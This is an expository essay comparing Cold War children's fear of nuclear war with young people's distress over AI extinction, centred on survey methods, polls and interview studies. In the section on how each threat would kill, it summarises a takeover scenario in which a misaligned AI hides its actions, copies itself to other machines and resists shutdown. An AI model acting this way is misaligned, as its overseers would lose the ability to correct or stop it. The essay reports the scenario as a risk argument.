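# Children's Cold War fear of nuclear war and young people's distress over AI catastrophe: a comparison

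## The two threats and what is being compared

Nuclear fear is worry, dread or distress about nuclear war. Schoolchildren in many countries reported it during the Cold War, the standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union that ended in 1991, and psychologists, psychiatrists and teachers spent much of the 1980s measuring it and arguing over how to respond. AI doom distress, which is newer, is distress at the thought that artificial intelligence will kill humanity or permanently take power away from it. Fears of losing a job to AI or of deepfakes are different, though the press tends to call all of these "AI anxiety". In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Coleman (2026) reports one therapist's term for the feeling, "techistential dread", which is broad enough to cover both losing a career and human extinction.

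### Nuclear fear, from the 1950s to 1991

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and over the next decade both superpowers exploded far larger ones in the open air. American children could watch some of these tests on television at home. *Honey, You're Scaring the Kids*, a history in The Appendix of how children's fear of the bomb became a political matter, includes the historian Spencer Weart's memory of watching a film of a hydrogen bomb test on television in April 1954, in "dread fascination". Children learned about civil defence, the government's programme for surviving an attack, through duck-and-cover drills and a cartoon turtle named Bert. Some child psychologists worried about what constant talk of the bomb was doing to children, but their concern had no political effect.

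In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments were probably closer to nuclear war than they had ever been. They avoided war, and in 1963 they signed a treaty that moved their nuclear tests underground. People gradually stopped talking about nuclear war in everyday life, even though the world's stock of warheads kept growing.

Research also declined. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986), a review by a Harvard psychiatrist, found that most studies dated from either the early 1960s or after 1980. The quiet of the late 1960s and 1970s is therefore partly a gap in the record, since few researchers were asking children about nuclear war. The one good source from near the end of that period is a survey by Jerald Bachman and colleagues, who asked large national samples of American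 high-school seniors the same questions every spring. In 1976, 7.2 per cent of the boys said they often worried about the chance of nuclear war. By 1982 this had risen to 31.2 per cent, and girls' answers had changed in much the same way.

That rise came before the event people remember best, the television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear strike on Kansas to an estimated 100 million viewers in November 1983. By then NATO was stationing Pershing and cruise missiles in Europe, and half of the American organisations working on peace, disarmament and defence dated from President Reagan's first term. According to The Appendix, adults in these years newly acknowledged children's fears in public and used them in politics. That seems right but incomplete. Bachman's question stayed the same while the answers changed, so more teenagers must also have been worrying.

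In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that scrapped a whole class of missiles, including the Pershing and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe. Nuclear fear declined in the following years, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

### AI doom distress, up to autumn 2026

For years, few people outside a small circle of philosophers and computer scientists discussed the idea that AI might kill everyone. Those specialists used "p(doom)" as shorthand for a person's guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

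The public warnings came in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in Vermeer, 2025, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*). The signatories included the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company (Michigan Public, 2025, *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*). When YouGov asked 20,810 US adults that spring how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", 19 per cent said very concerned and 27 per cent said somewhat concerned.

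This kind of concern does not seem to have troubled most people much. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken just before the summer of 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned with a post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

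Subtracting the 2023 figure from that one would be misleading, because it is easier to be concerned about something that could "potentially threaten human survival" than about the end of the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better measure of change, since it compares YouGov's own results from 2023 and 2026. Concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and stayed flat among conservatives, at 45 and then 44 per cent.

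### How each threat would kill

The flash from a nuclear warhead burns people and sets fire to buildings for miles around, and seconds later the blast wave collapses buildings on the people inside. Fallout, the radioactive dust that settles over the following hours and days, reaches further and sickens people who never saw the explosion. Survivors would be left without hospitals, clean water or food. The slowest effect, which might also be the largest, is nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities could rise high enough to dim the sun for years, and harvests would fail even in countries that had not been attacked. The astronomer Carl Sagan brought this idea to a mass readership in *Parade* magazine in 1983. Scientists still disagree about how severe nuclear winter would be and whether any nuclear war could kill everyone, but the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 proved that the weapons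 work.

AI has not caused a disaster like Hiroshima, and the account of how it would kill people has more steps than the one for nuclear war. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) separates two routes. In the first, people use powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to design a disease or wreck power and water systems. In the second, people lose control of the AI itself. A company builds a system that is better than humans at most things, including building AI. The system helps make its own successors faster than anyone can check them. Its goals turn out to differ from the ones its makers intended. Because being switched off would stop it from reaching those goals, it hides what it is doing, copies itself to other machines and resists shutdown. It kills people because they are in its way, not out of hatred.

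Sceptics push back hardest on the last step, the killing. According to an analysis in Scientific American, a germ lethal to 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, enough to revive the species. The analysis nonetheless concludes that a combination of germs could probably come close to killing everyone, and that the hard part for an AI would be reaching communities that shut themselves away. The AI story is an argument, and a child who hears only its conclusion has very little to picture, whereas a child can picture a mushroom cloud after seeing one photograph.

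### Worry, distress and disorder

A worry is a thought that troubles someone. For example, a 14-year-old might see a video claiming that AI will kill everyone, ask about it at dinner, and be thinking about football practice an hour later.

Distress is suffering that lasts or intrudes. For example, another 14-year-old has lain awake several nights a week for a month and has trouble following lessons because the thought keeps coming back. She still goes to school and sees her friends.

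A disorder is a diagnosable condition that impairs daily life. In this case, the 14-year-old has worried on most days for seven months, about AI and now about many other things, cannot stop, sleeps badly and no longer goes to school. A clinician might well diagnose generalised anxiety disorder, for which the American diagnostic manual requires at least six months of excessive worry that the person finds hard to control. The manual has no separate diagnosis for fear of nuclear war or of AI.

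The numbers fall steeply between the first level and the second. In a 1984 survey of more than a thousand Toronto students, which Beardslee summarises, 63 per cent rated nuclear war a very important worry, while 8 per cent felt fear or anxiety about it almost every day. Twice as many as felt that near-daily fear, 16 per cent, had gone to someone at school for counselling or advice about it, so asking for help is a poor measure of severity. None of the three figures shows how many students had a disorder.

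### Six points of comparison

The relevance of the nuclear experience to distress over AI depends on how similar the two cases are in six respects: the source of the fear, expert agreement, the sense of control, the timescale, the media channels and the available support.

Governments owned nuclear weapons, and only they could fire them. AI is a commercial product, and some of the most prominent warnings about it come from the people who make it. Children also use AI themselves, which was never true of nuclear weapons. A majority of American teenagers use AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

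Experts agree much less about the danger from AI than they did about the danger from nuclear war. Cold War experts disagreed about how likely a war was and how to prevent one, but they broadly agreed that it would be a catastrophe. AI experts disagree about whether the danger is real, and the guesses Axios collected about its likelihood range from "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" to 99.99 per cent.

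A sense of control is the belief that one's own actions, or those of one's group, can change the outcome. The two cases look closer in this respect. Most of the Toronto students thought they had no influence over whether a nuclear attack happened, and that their parents had little. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not said what anyone was supposed to do about the threat.

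The two threats also differ in timescale. Soviet missiles needed about half an hour to reach the United States, and the war could have come on any day or never. Warnings about AI often include a date. In the text that AfroTech reproduces, Coxon wrote that many of the people building AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade", when a child who is 14 in 2026 will be about 18.

Children in the 1980s learned about nuclear war mainly from television, newspapers and school. A parent who knew about a broadcast in advance could forbid it or watch it with them. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother of three who came across warnings of extinction from AI on social media while walking home after dropping her youngest at school. A teenager with a phone can come across them the same way, with no adult present.

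Support for frightened children was patchy during the Cold War. Of 913 Californian pupils surveyed in 1983, 51 per cent said they had never spoken to their parents about nuclear war. Yet by the mid-1980s teachers had founded groups such as Educators for Social Responsibility and were writing lessons about it. In the autumn of 2026 the most visible help for AI doom distress comes from private therapists, and the clients in Coleman's account seem to be working adults, some in the technology industry.

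### The ages do not match

Most of what psychologists learned about nuclear fear came from schoolchildren. The studies in Beardslee's review covered Finns aged 12 to 18, Swedes aged 13 to 15, Californians aged 11 to 19 and American high school seniors. Polls about AI have mostly surveyed adults. YouGov, Quinnipiac University Poll and the research group Rethink Priorities, which polled 2,444 Americans in April 2023, all did so. The youngest age group in such polls is usually 18 to 29.

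Two Pew Research Center surveys suggest that young adults' views on AI should not be used as a proxy for teenagers' views. In February 2026, 48 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Teenagers were less negative than either group. When Pew asked 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 about the next 20 years in autumn 2025, 26 per cent gave a negative answer. The months between the surveys and the recruitment of teenagers through their parents may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

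Society in 20 years is a much milder subject than extinction. The teenagers with a negative view could give their reasons in their own words, and Courthouse News reports that 34 per cent of them mentioned overreliance on AI and 25 per cent mentioned job losses. Some also feared that AI would turn against humanity, but no figure is given for them. A Gallup survey does include people under 18, but it covers everyone from 14 to 29, so it mixes school pupils with adults. Its main finding, reported in The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), was that hope and excitement had fallen since the year before and anger had grown. Both surveys predate September 2026, so they cannot show how that month's warnings affected schoolchildren.

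Even among the Toronto school students, those who felt daily fear of nuclear war were younger than their classmates. This is another reason to doubt that a figure for 25-year-olds applies to 12-year-olds.

### Two simple views

A common reaction to young people's distress over AI is that it is the latest version of an old fear and will pass. *The Appendix* quotes a therapist who told the *Washington Post* in 2007 that children's fear of nuclear annihilation had "dissipated" and that global warming had taken its place.

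In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) traces an "existential mood" back beyond the nuclear bomb to the nineteenth century, when Byron wrote a poem about a world empty of people and physicists worked out that the Earth must one day become uninhabitable. Torres takes no comfort from this history and thinks the present predicament is getting worse.

The view combines two claims, that the fears are alike and that such fears fade, and the second is less certain than it sounds. Nuclear fear seems to have faded twice, after 1963 while the arsenals grew and after 1987 while governments were dismantling missiles. Parents can reasonably wait for the fear to wear off if the first episode is the better guide. But if the second is, "it will pass" is a prediction that the danger from AI will recede, which child psychology cannot support.

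The opposite reaction is that nothing like this has happened before. Coleman reports that Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, has "never seen an existential threat like this" in her "clinical lifetime". But that covers only one career, and a therapist who qualified after 1991 would have missed nuclear fear at its height. A better argument for this view comes from the differences already described, above all the stated deadline and experts' disagreement over whether the danger exists. The view would be weaker if frightened children in 2026 talked and coped much as children did during the Cold War. If it is right, clinicians have little to learn from the nuclear studies and will have to start afresh with the children they see now.

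## Surveys of how many young people are afraid

Clinicians who want to use the nuclear studies need to know how common the fear was, but the published figures vary widely. In surveys from the first half of the 1980s, about a fifth of the teenagers in a Chicago study raised nuclear war or nuclear energy as a concern, while about four-fifths of those in a Finnish study listed war among their main fears. Finland's border with the Soviet Union may have made Finns more afraid, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in the survey questions. Polls on AI are also hard to compare because their questions differ.

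### Asking about the future without mentioning war

*Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* (1964), by the New York psychologist Sibylle Escalona, reports answers that she and her colleagues collected from 311 children aged 10 to 17 between the summer of 1962 and February 1963. To learn what children would bring up on their own, the researchers tried to word the questions so that nothing suggested war or politics. One question began "Think about the world as it may be about 10 years from now" and asked how it might differ from the present. Others asked how the child would like it to be different and what the child would ask for with three wishes. Children wrote a good deal about robots, flying cars and trips to the moon, but 218 of them (70 per cent) also wrote about war and peace.

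A child who mentions war is not necessarily afraid of it, and some of the older pupils wrote at length about disarmament and the United Nations. Of the children who mentioned war, 35 per cent thought a destructive one very possible. The share who mentioned war rose with social class, from 39 per cent of the poorest children to 62 per cent of the lower-middle-class children and all of the upper-middle-class ones. The figure for the poorest children excludes a small group of 12- and 13-year-olds from Harlem, who were the most pessimistic children in the study. Escalona thought that children with pressing worries about money, school or gangs had less "room" for remote dangers.

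Escalona warned that the material supported no general conclusions, "not even about New York City". These were pilot studies with four versions of the questionnaire, and some children answered before the Cuban missile crisis and others during or after it. She was also convinced from the start that uncertainty about mankind's future was harming children's development, and she thought the first duty of professionals was social action to prevent a nuclear war.

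Another psychologist, Milton Schwebel, gave questionnaires to schoolchildren in the same period, after the Berlin crisis of 1961. The Harvard Crimson (1984) reported that the two surveys differed in size and method, but both found that children feared nuclear war and that many expected the bomb to go off. This agreement makes the findings somewhat more credible. But both psychologists surveyed children during some of the most dangerous months of the Cold War, so their results are a poor guide to the calmer years before and after.

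### The psychiatrists' questionnaires, 1978 to 1980

In 1977 the American Psychiatric Association created a task force on the psychological effects of nuclear weapons and nuclear power. John Mack and William Beardslee of Harvard Medical School led its work with young people. Between 1978 and 1980 they gave questionnaires to 1,143 students, most of them adolescents, at schools in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore, and published the results in 1982. The first version of the questionnaire asked for short essays in reply to questions such as "What does the word nuclear bring to mind?", and the two later versions offered fixed answers.

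Most students in the 1980 sample thought nuclear war was possible, and a substantial minority thought it likely. About 40 per cent across the three samples had become aware of the danger by age 12, according to the passage from Mack and Beardslee's article that The Crimson reprinted.

But every question was about nuclear matters, such as bombs and reactors, so students could tell what interested the researchers and may have reported more fear than they usually felt. The questionnaire also gave them no way to say that other things, such as exams, worried them more. Beardslee later conceded both points and the lack of systematic sampling, and called the results preliminary. The study is good evidence that some teenagers had vivid and frightening ideas about nuclear war, but it doesn't reliably measure how many did.

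Others then copied the method with even less control over who answered. At a "Day of Dialogue" that Educators for Social Responsibility sponsored in 1982, high school students filled in thousands of similar questionnaires. A senior at Newton North High School in Massachusetts surveyed 950 schoolmates. These were convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to reach, and a large convenience sample can be just as unrepresentative as a small one.

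### The same question every spring

Bachman's yearly survey, Monitoring the Future, began at the University of Michigan in 1975 and avoided most of these faults. Each spring its researchers surveyed most of the seniors in selected classes at a national sample of about 130 public and private high schools. The yearly samples between 1976 and 1982 ranged from 16,662 to 18,924 students. The researchers asked students how often, "of all the problems facing the nation today", they worried about each item on a list that included the chance of nuclear war, crime, pollution and drug abuse. Students could answer never, seldom, sometimes or often.

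By 1982, the share of boys who said "often" had risen to almost a third, and the share who said "never" had fallen from 19.9 per cent in 1976 to 4.6 per cent. For later years, the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' table *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems* combines "often" and "sometimes". On that broader measure, 69.4 per cent of seniors worried about nuclear war in 1984, 41.5 per cent in 1991 and 21.6 per cent in 1996. A journalist in the early 1980s could fairly have reported that a third of high school seniors were worried or that two-thirds were, depending on whether "sometimes" was counted.

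The largest fall in a single year came between spring 1986 and spring 1987, when the figure dropped from 69.1 to 58.3 per cent. The summits between Reagan and Gorbachev, which had begun in 1985, might explain this drop, but the treaty that scrapped the missiles in Europe cannot, because it was still several months away.

Teenagers still worried about other problems as the Cold War ended. The share worried about pollution rose from 44.2 per cent in 1986 to 72.8 per cent in 1993. Crime and violence worried more seniors than nuclear war did in every year from 1984 to 1996, even when nuclear fear was highest.

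The same survey measured seniors' agreement with the statement that "nuclear or biological annihilation will probably be the fate of all mankind" within their lifetime. Between 1976 and 1982 agreement rose from 23.1 to 35.3 per cent among boys and from 20.2 to 36.0 per cent among girls. Yet in 1982 most seniors also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again. Some students must have agreed with only one of the statements, but the second result is a reason not to treat agreement with the first as a considered forecast.

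Diamond and Bachman (1986), in *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, distinguished "nuclear concern" from "nuclear despair". According to Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis, they used the first term mainly for frequent worry about the risk of war and the second for the belief that annihilation was coming. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reported that the two were barely related in the Michigan data, so how often a student worried about nuclear war was a poor guide to whether that student expected to die in one. The paper concluded that "nuclear anxiety" was too muddled a concept to support reliable claims about politics or mental health.

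Diamond and Bachman also found that, over the decade, young people tended to retreat to the view that nuclear war was not an imminent problem rather than become fatalistic.

### Open, prompted and ranked questions

The Toronto survey of 1984 asked students about their worries with both an open question and a prompted one. When students wrote down their three greatest worries in answer to the open question, 51 per cent mentioned war and peace, more than mentioned anything else. When the same students rated a list of nine worries, 63 per cent called nuclear war very important, but it ranked second, behind the death of a parent. Presumably few teenagers think of writing down a parent's death until they see it on a list, and then most of them recognise it as a worry.

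The Toronto researchers also asked about hopes, and 41 per cent of respondents mentioned work while 29 per cent mentioned peace. A newspaper that reported only these answers would have given the impression that young people were preoccupied with jobs.

In May 1983, John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor surveyed 913 students aged 11 to 19 in the San Jose and Los Angeles areas of California, hiding nuclear war in a list of 20 possible worries. Students first rated each worry on a four-step scale from not worried to very worried. Nuclear war came third, after a parent's death and bad grades, with 58 per cent at the worried end of the scale. When the students then picked their five greatest worries, nuclear war moved up to second place. Apparently bad grades troubled many students a little, but more students counted nuclear war among their greatest worries.

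Surveys also asked young people whether they expected a nuclear war. More than half of the Californians thought that the United States and the Soviet Union would fight one in their lifetime, and 33 per cent said they often thought about nuclear war. In a national Gallup poll of 514 teenagers in 1984, 51 per cent called a nuclear war in their lifetime somewhat likely and another 15 per cent called it very likely. A survey of 10,720 New Jersey high school students, *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, found that only a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States and a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast. The Gallup figure may be so much higher because calling a war "somewhat likely" is a much weaker claim than saying you expect one.

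The Chicago and Finnish results look less contradictory in this light. The Chicago researchers interviewed 356 students in their third year of high school and asked a general question about problems facing the world, which could include hunger or pollution. About a fifth raised nuclear war or nuclear energy. The Finnish researchers asked 6,851 people aged 12 to 18 for their three main fears about their own lives and futures, and 81 per cent listed war. The question was part of a postal survey about health habits, so the young people had no reason to think war was the subject. But the Finnish category included war of any kind, and each person had three chances to mention it.

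### The charge against the researchers, and their reply

By 1983 the surveys had become political. *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears* (Mirga, 1983) described a hearing at which three children told a US House committee about their fears. "I want a future, too," said Jessica Fiedler, who was 11. The committee's Republicans had objected strongly to letting the children testify. Mack told the committee that worry had grown since 1975, while a researcher from Tufts University ridiculed focusing on nuclear war over children's other worries.

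The best-known attack was "Terrorizing Children", a 1985 essay by Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn in the magazine Commentary. According to a later Commentary article, they charged that amateurs in survey work had produced most of the studies, and that even the others combined "methodological shoddiness with overt political purpose". The later article added that fear passes easily from adults to children. A psychiatrist who announces on thin evidence that children are terrified, and prescribes lessons about the bomb, could therefore cause the fear he or she means to treat. Crisis Magazine went further and blamed the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, for traumatising children.

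The political charge had some basis. Many of the researchers openly wanted disarmament. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, a review, records that in 1982 members of the American Psychological Association widely supported a resolution for an immediate halt to the arms race. Researchers with strong views can still run a fair survey, but the Crimson made a more damaging objection to how researchers interpreted calm. Some writers on nuclear fear attributed it to "denial" or "psychic numbing". If a child's cheerfulness counts as evidence of hidden harm from the bomb, and fear counts as evidence of harm too, then no survey result could count against the theory.

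Robert Coles, a child psychiatrist at Harvard, thought that questionnaires could not show what mattered to a child and that researchers should ask which children were frightened. He came to believe from his own long interviews that mainly the children of well-off parents feared nuclear war, especially those whose parents were active in the anti-nuclear movement.

Mack and Beardslee accepted much of the criticism. They had already written that their questionnaire could not show how much nuclear war mattered to young people compared with other problems, or how views differed between regions, and Mack asked for caution in "claiming importance for the findings thus far". Beardslee replied in 1986 that later studies had corrected many of the faults. Goldenring and Doctor, for example, had placed nuclear war among 19 other worries. The Crimson described what seems to be the same survey as an attempt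 by a California paediatrician "to hide his agenda", although a careful survey researcher would recommend hiding the subject. Tony Wagner, the head of Educators for Social Responsibility, told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that "the last thing anyone wants to do is instill fear where there is none". He too cited survey evidence, from an association of school principals.

Monitoring the Future is the strongest evidence against Adelson and Finn's criticisms. Professional survey researchers ran it with national samples, and they had been asking about nuclear war since before the freeze campaign began. Amateurism and biased wording cannot explain why the share of boys who often worried more than quadrupled in six years. However, the survey cannot settle Crisis Magazine's claim that campaigners frightened teenagers, because it measured the fear without identifying its source.

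The national samples are also evidence against Coles's claim about class. In 1982, seniors who did not plan to go to college gave more pessimistic answers than those who did, and 46 per cent of Black seniors agreed with the statement about annihilation, compared with 34 per cent of white seniors. Escalona, however, found that poor children mentioned war far less often. One possible explanation is that poor teenagers with more urgent problems do not bring up nuclear war but readily admit to worrying about it when asked. The Chicago study found no difference by social class in who raised nuclear issues, but it does not settle the matter because its sample ran only from lower to upper middle class.

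By the early 1980s, a large minority of American teenagers in their last year of school often worried about nuclear war, and most worried at least sometimes. These worries were not confined to activists' children, and they grew and then faded within about 15 years. The national surveys leave out younger children and teenagers who had dropped out of school, and they don't measure how much distress the worry caused. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly of adults, and found that people reported fear when asked but did not think about nuclear war very often. She calculated that Americans in effect put their chance of dying in a nuclear attack at about one in three, yet most went about their lives as usual. Students reported more distress than their parents did, although Fiske was unsure whether they felt more distress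 or were just more willing to report it.

### Polls on AI and extinction

Pollsters have asked American adults about the possibility of extinction in several ways. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a Yahoo News survey of 1,770 adults that YouGov conducted in October 2025. In March 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a mid-September poll, taken about a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The table lists these polls with two from the previous section.

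| Date | Source | What the poll asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | SmarterArticles | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| March 2026 | YouGov | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | 41% somewhat or very concerned |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely (registered voters) |
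| September 2026 | The Express Tribune | How great is the risk that AI could destroy humanity? | About two-thirds say at least moderate |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

Belief in extinction was half as common in the June 2026 poll as in the October 2025 poll, probably because the two polls worded their questions about likelihood differently and surveyed different groups. "Destroy humanity", for instance, could include a ruined civilisation with survivors, which "go extinct" rules out. A real fall of that size is unlikely, because YouGov (2025) found concern about AI ending the human race rising during 2025, and its later polling shows liberals more concerned in 2026 than in 2023 and conservatives about the same.

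Naming a threat also raises the share of people who report concern, as it did in Toronto. In a 2023 poll, YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, and 43 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned. When the poll later named particular causes, more people were concerned about several of them, including AI. This is inconsistent, because anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should be at least as concerned that something will. YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it.

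The AI polls also resemble the adult surveys that Fiske reviewed, in that many people say the danger is real but few act as though it were on their minds. Very few voters in Jain's poll ranked AI as a top issue, and in the Yahoo survey 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, said of its September poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Many adults also still think about nuclear war. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55 per cent picked it.

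In Diamond and Bachman's terms, a question about how likely extinction is comes close to measuring despair, and a question about how worried someone is comes close to measuring concern. The two questions may identify different people, as despair and concern mostly did among the high school seniors.

### Young adults

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who said they were more concerned rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in June 2026, the first time a majority of that age group had said so.

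Concern about AI in daily life is a poor stand-in for distress over AI catastrophe. In Pew's 2023 survey, 42 per cent of young adults were concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 65 and over. But in YouGov's 2023 poll, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

Other youth polls from 2026 show that young people are gloomy, but not that AI is the cause. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that in Harvard's September poll of 18- to 29-year-olds, 9 per cent thought the country was going in the right direction and 62 per cent thought it was on the wrong track. Slightly more expected to be worse off than their parents than better off. *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans* (Boles, 2026) reports that the leaders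 of the Harvard institute behind the poll think the way forward is to persuade young adults that getting involved can change things. In August, *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) found suspicion and fatalism about AI in a survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34. Three per cent said they had lost a job because of AI, and 24 per cent knew someone who had.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The question left open which risks they meant, so some may have been thinking of extinction and others of deepfakes or unemployment.

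### The missing survey of under-18s

No published survey of people under 18 appears to include a question about extinction from AI. No version of Goldenring and Doctor's list of 20 worries includes AI, and no school survey repeats a question about AI catastrophe every spring. It is therefore impossible to say whether distress over AI catastrophe is more or less common among 14-year-olds now than fear of nuclear war was in 1983.

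The closest evidence comes from Pew's survey of American teenagers in autumn 2025, in which those with a negative view of AI's effect on society explained why in their own words. The most common reason, overreliance on AI, came from only about 9 per cent of the whole sample, and presumably fewer wrote about AI turning against humanity. This is weak evidence that extinction was not a leading worry among teenagers at the time, because the question was about AI rather than their worries in general.

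In a well-known 2021 survey about climate change by the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues, 56 per cent of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries agreed that "humanity is doomed". It is not clear what they meant. One person might agree because she expects everyone to die, and another because he is disgusted with politicians and expects life to get worse. The American seniors who agreed with the statement about annihilation may have been just as mixed a group. If researchers copied the question to fill the gap on AI, the answers would be even harder to interpret, because "doomed" could also mean living on under the control of machines or never finding a job.

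The Toronto survey would be a better model. Its researchers asked students for their greatest worries before showing them a list, and also asked how often they felt afraid. A survey on AI could do the same, then ask those who name AI as a worry what they think will happen. Starting with the open question would also partly answer Commentary's objection, because a 12-year-old who has never heard that AI might kill everyone could answer that question without learning the idea from the questionnaire.

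## What young people say in interviews, essays and drawings

Interviews, essays and drawings can show what teenagers pictured when they worried about nuclear war, while a percentage shows only how many worried. Two students might both tick "often" on a questionnaire even though one lies in bed listening for aircraft and the other thinks about the bomb only during the evening news, mostly with anger at politicians. Their interviews, essays or drawings could show that difference, as well as things nobody thought to ask about, such as a plan to move out of the city.

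Interviews, essays and drawings can't show how many young people feel the same way. The groups are small and mostly local, and researchers choose which answers to print. Asking teenagers about nuclear weapons also prompts them to discuss a subject they might not have raised themselves. In the Brookings podcast *Teens are using AI but not how we think*, a Pew researcher argued for using both anecdotes, to understand people's experiences, and representative surveys, to learn what holds across all American teenagers.

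### Essays from 1978

Beardslee printed seven of the essay answers he and Mack collected from Boston-area students in 1978. Asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, one student wrote of "big grey clouds, pipes and smokestacks, red warning lights" and of dead wildlife and people. Another student's list included danger, sadness, cancer, children, waste and pollution. A third thought of stars, planets and darkness, and a fourth thought only of "the world's final demise".

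Pipes, smokestacks and waste suggest a power station more than a war. Some of these students may have been thinking of leaks and cancer, and a survey that counted "nuclear concern" would have grouped them with classmates who feared missiles.

The other three answers are more clearly about weapons. One student remembered learning about the bomb in junior high school and being terrified that a single one could destroy "every human being in my whole world". This could mean everyone on the planet or everyone the student knew. Another thought the human race might not have much time left unless people did something about the weapons. The third had learned "how stupid some adults can be", and sometimes began to think that death "may not be as far off as I would like it to be".

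That last student was scared only "once in a while" but was already reproaching adults in 1978. The Appendix argues that by the time of *The Day After* adults had come to hear children's nuclear fears as a reproach, and quotes a *Washington Post* columnist who thought the people in charge were "not careful enough". None of the seven answers mentions the Soviet Union, and the student who found the bomb terrifying wrote that "our nation" had discovered it first.

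Beardslee chose these answers to show how deep the concern could go, so they are probably among the most vivid he had. He did not include students who wrote "not much". Across the study he found a good deal of pessimism about the future but no shared political opinion, and very few students had taken an active political position.

### Thirty-one teenagers in Boston

In 1982 Lisa Goodman and John Mack, working with Beardslee and Roberta Snow, interviewed 31 Boston-area teenagers once each. Peace Magazine's *Dealing With Nuclear Anxieties In Children* gives their ages as 14 to 19. The researchers published the results in 1983. They did not choose the teenagers for their views on nuclear weapons, but they were hardly neutral themselves. Snow led the Boston programme of the teachers' group Educators for Social Responsibility.

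All 31 teenagers said that nuclear weapons affected their lives every day. Most of the time the worry stayed at the back of their minds until a newspaper or television report reminded them of it. Some tried not to dwell on it, while others said they worried constantly. They expected annihilation fairly soon, if not right away.

Several young people said they had changed their plans. Some intended to move away from the cities, and a few had decided not to have children. They also said the threat made them live more in the present. One boy complained that he had no say over whether his country made nuclear weapons, and that "at any minute there goes the bomb". He compared the feeling to "being in a tunnel and having to fight and nothing is around you". He feared a sudden explosion, but he mostly described having nothing to fight against.

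Their politics were less radical than critics of this research might have guessed. Most did not want the United States to disarm on its own, and they thought some nuclear weapons were necessary given the international situation, though having them did not make anyone feel safer. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that teenagers were repeating what campaigners had told them, because a teenager who wanted a freeze on both sides could also have opposed disarming alone.

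The unanimity is hard to believe, given that fewer than one in ten Toronto students reported near-daily fear two years later. Teenagers can be affected without being afraid, but Beardslee's summary also describes the Boston teenagers as afraid every day. The more likely explanation is that the interview itself encouraged these answers. A teenager who has agreed to spend a session discussing nuclear war with a concerned adult will search for times when it came to mind, and in 1982 the previous night's news would usually have supplied one. The interviews are good evidence of what the fear was like for teenagers who had it, but not of how often teenagers felt it.

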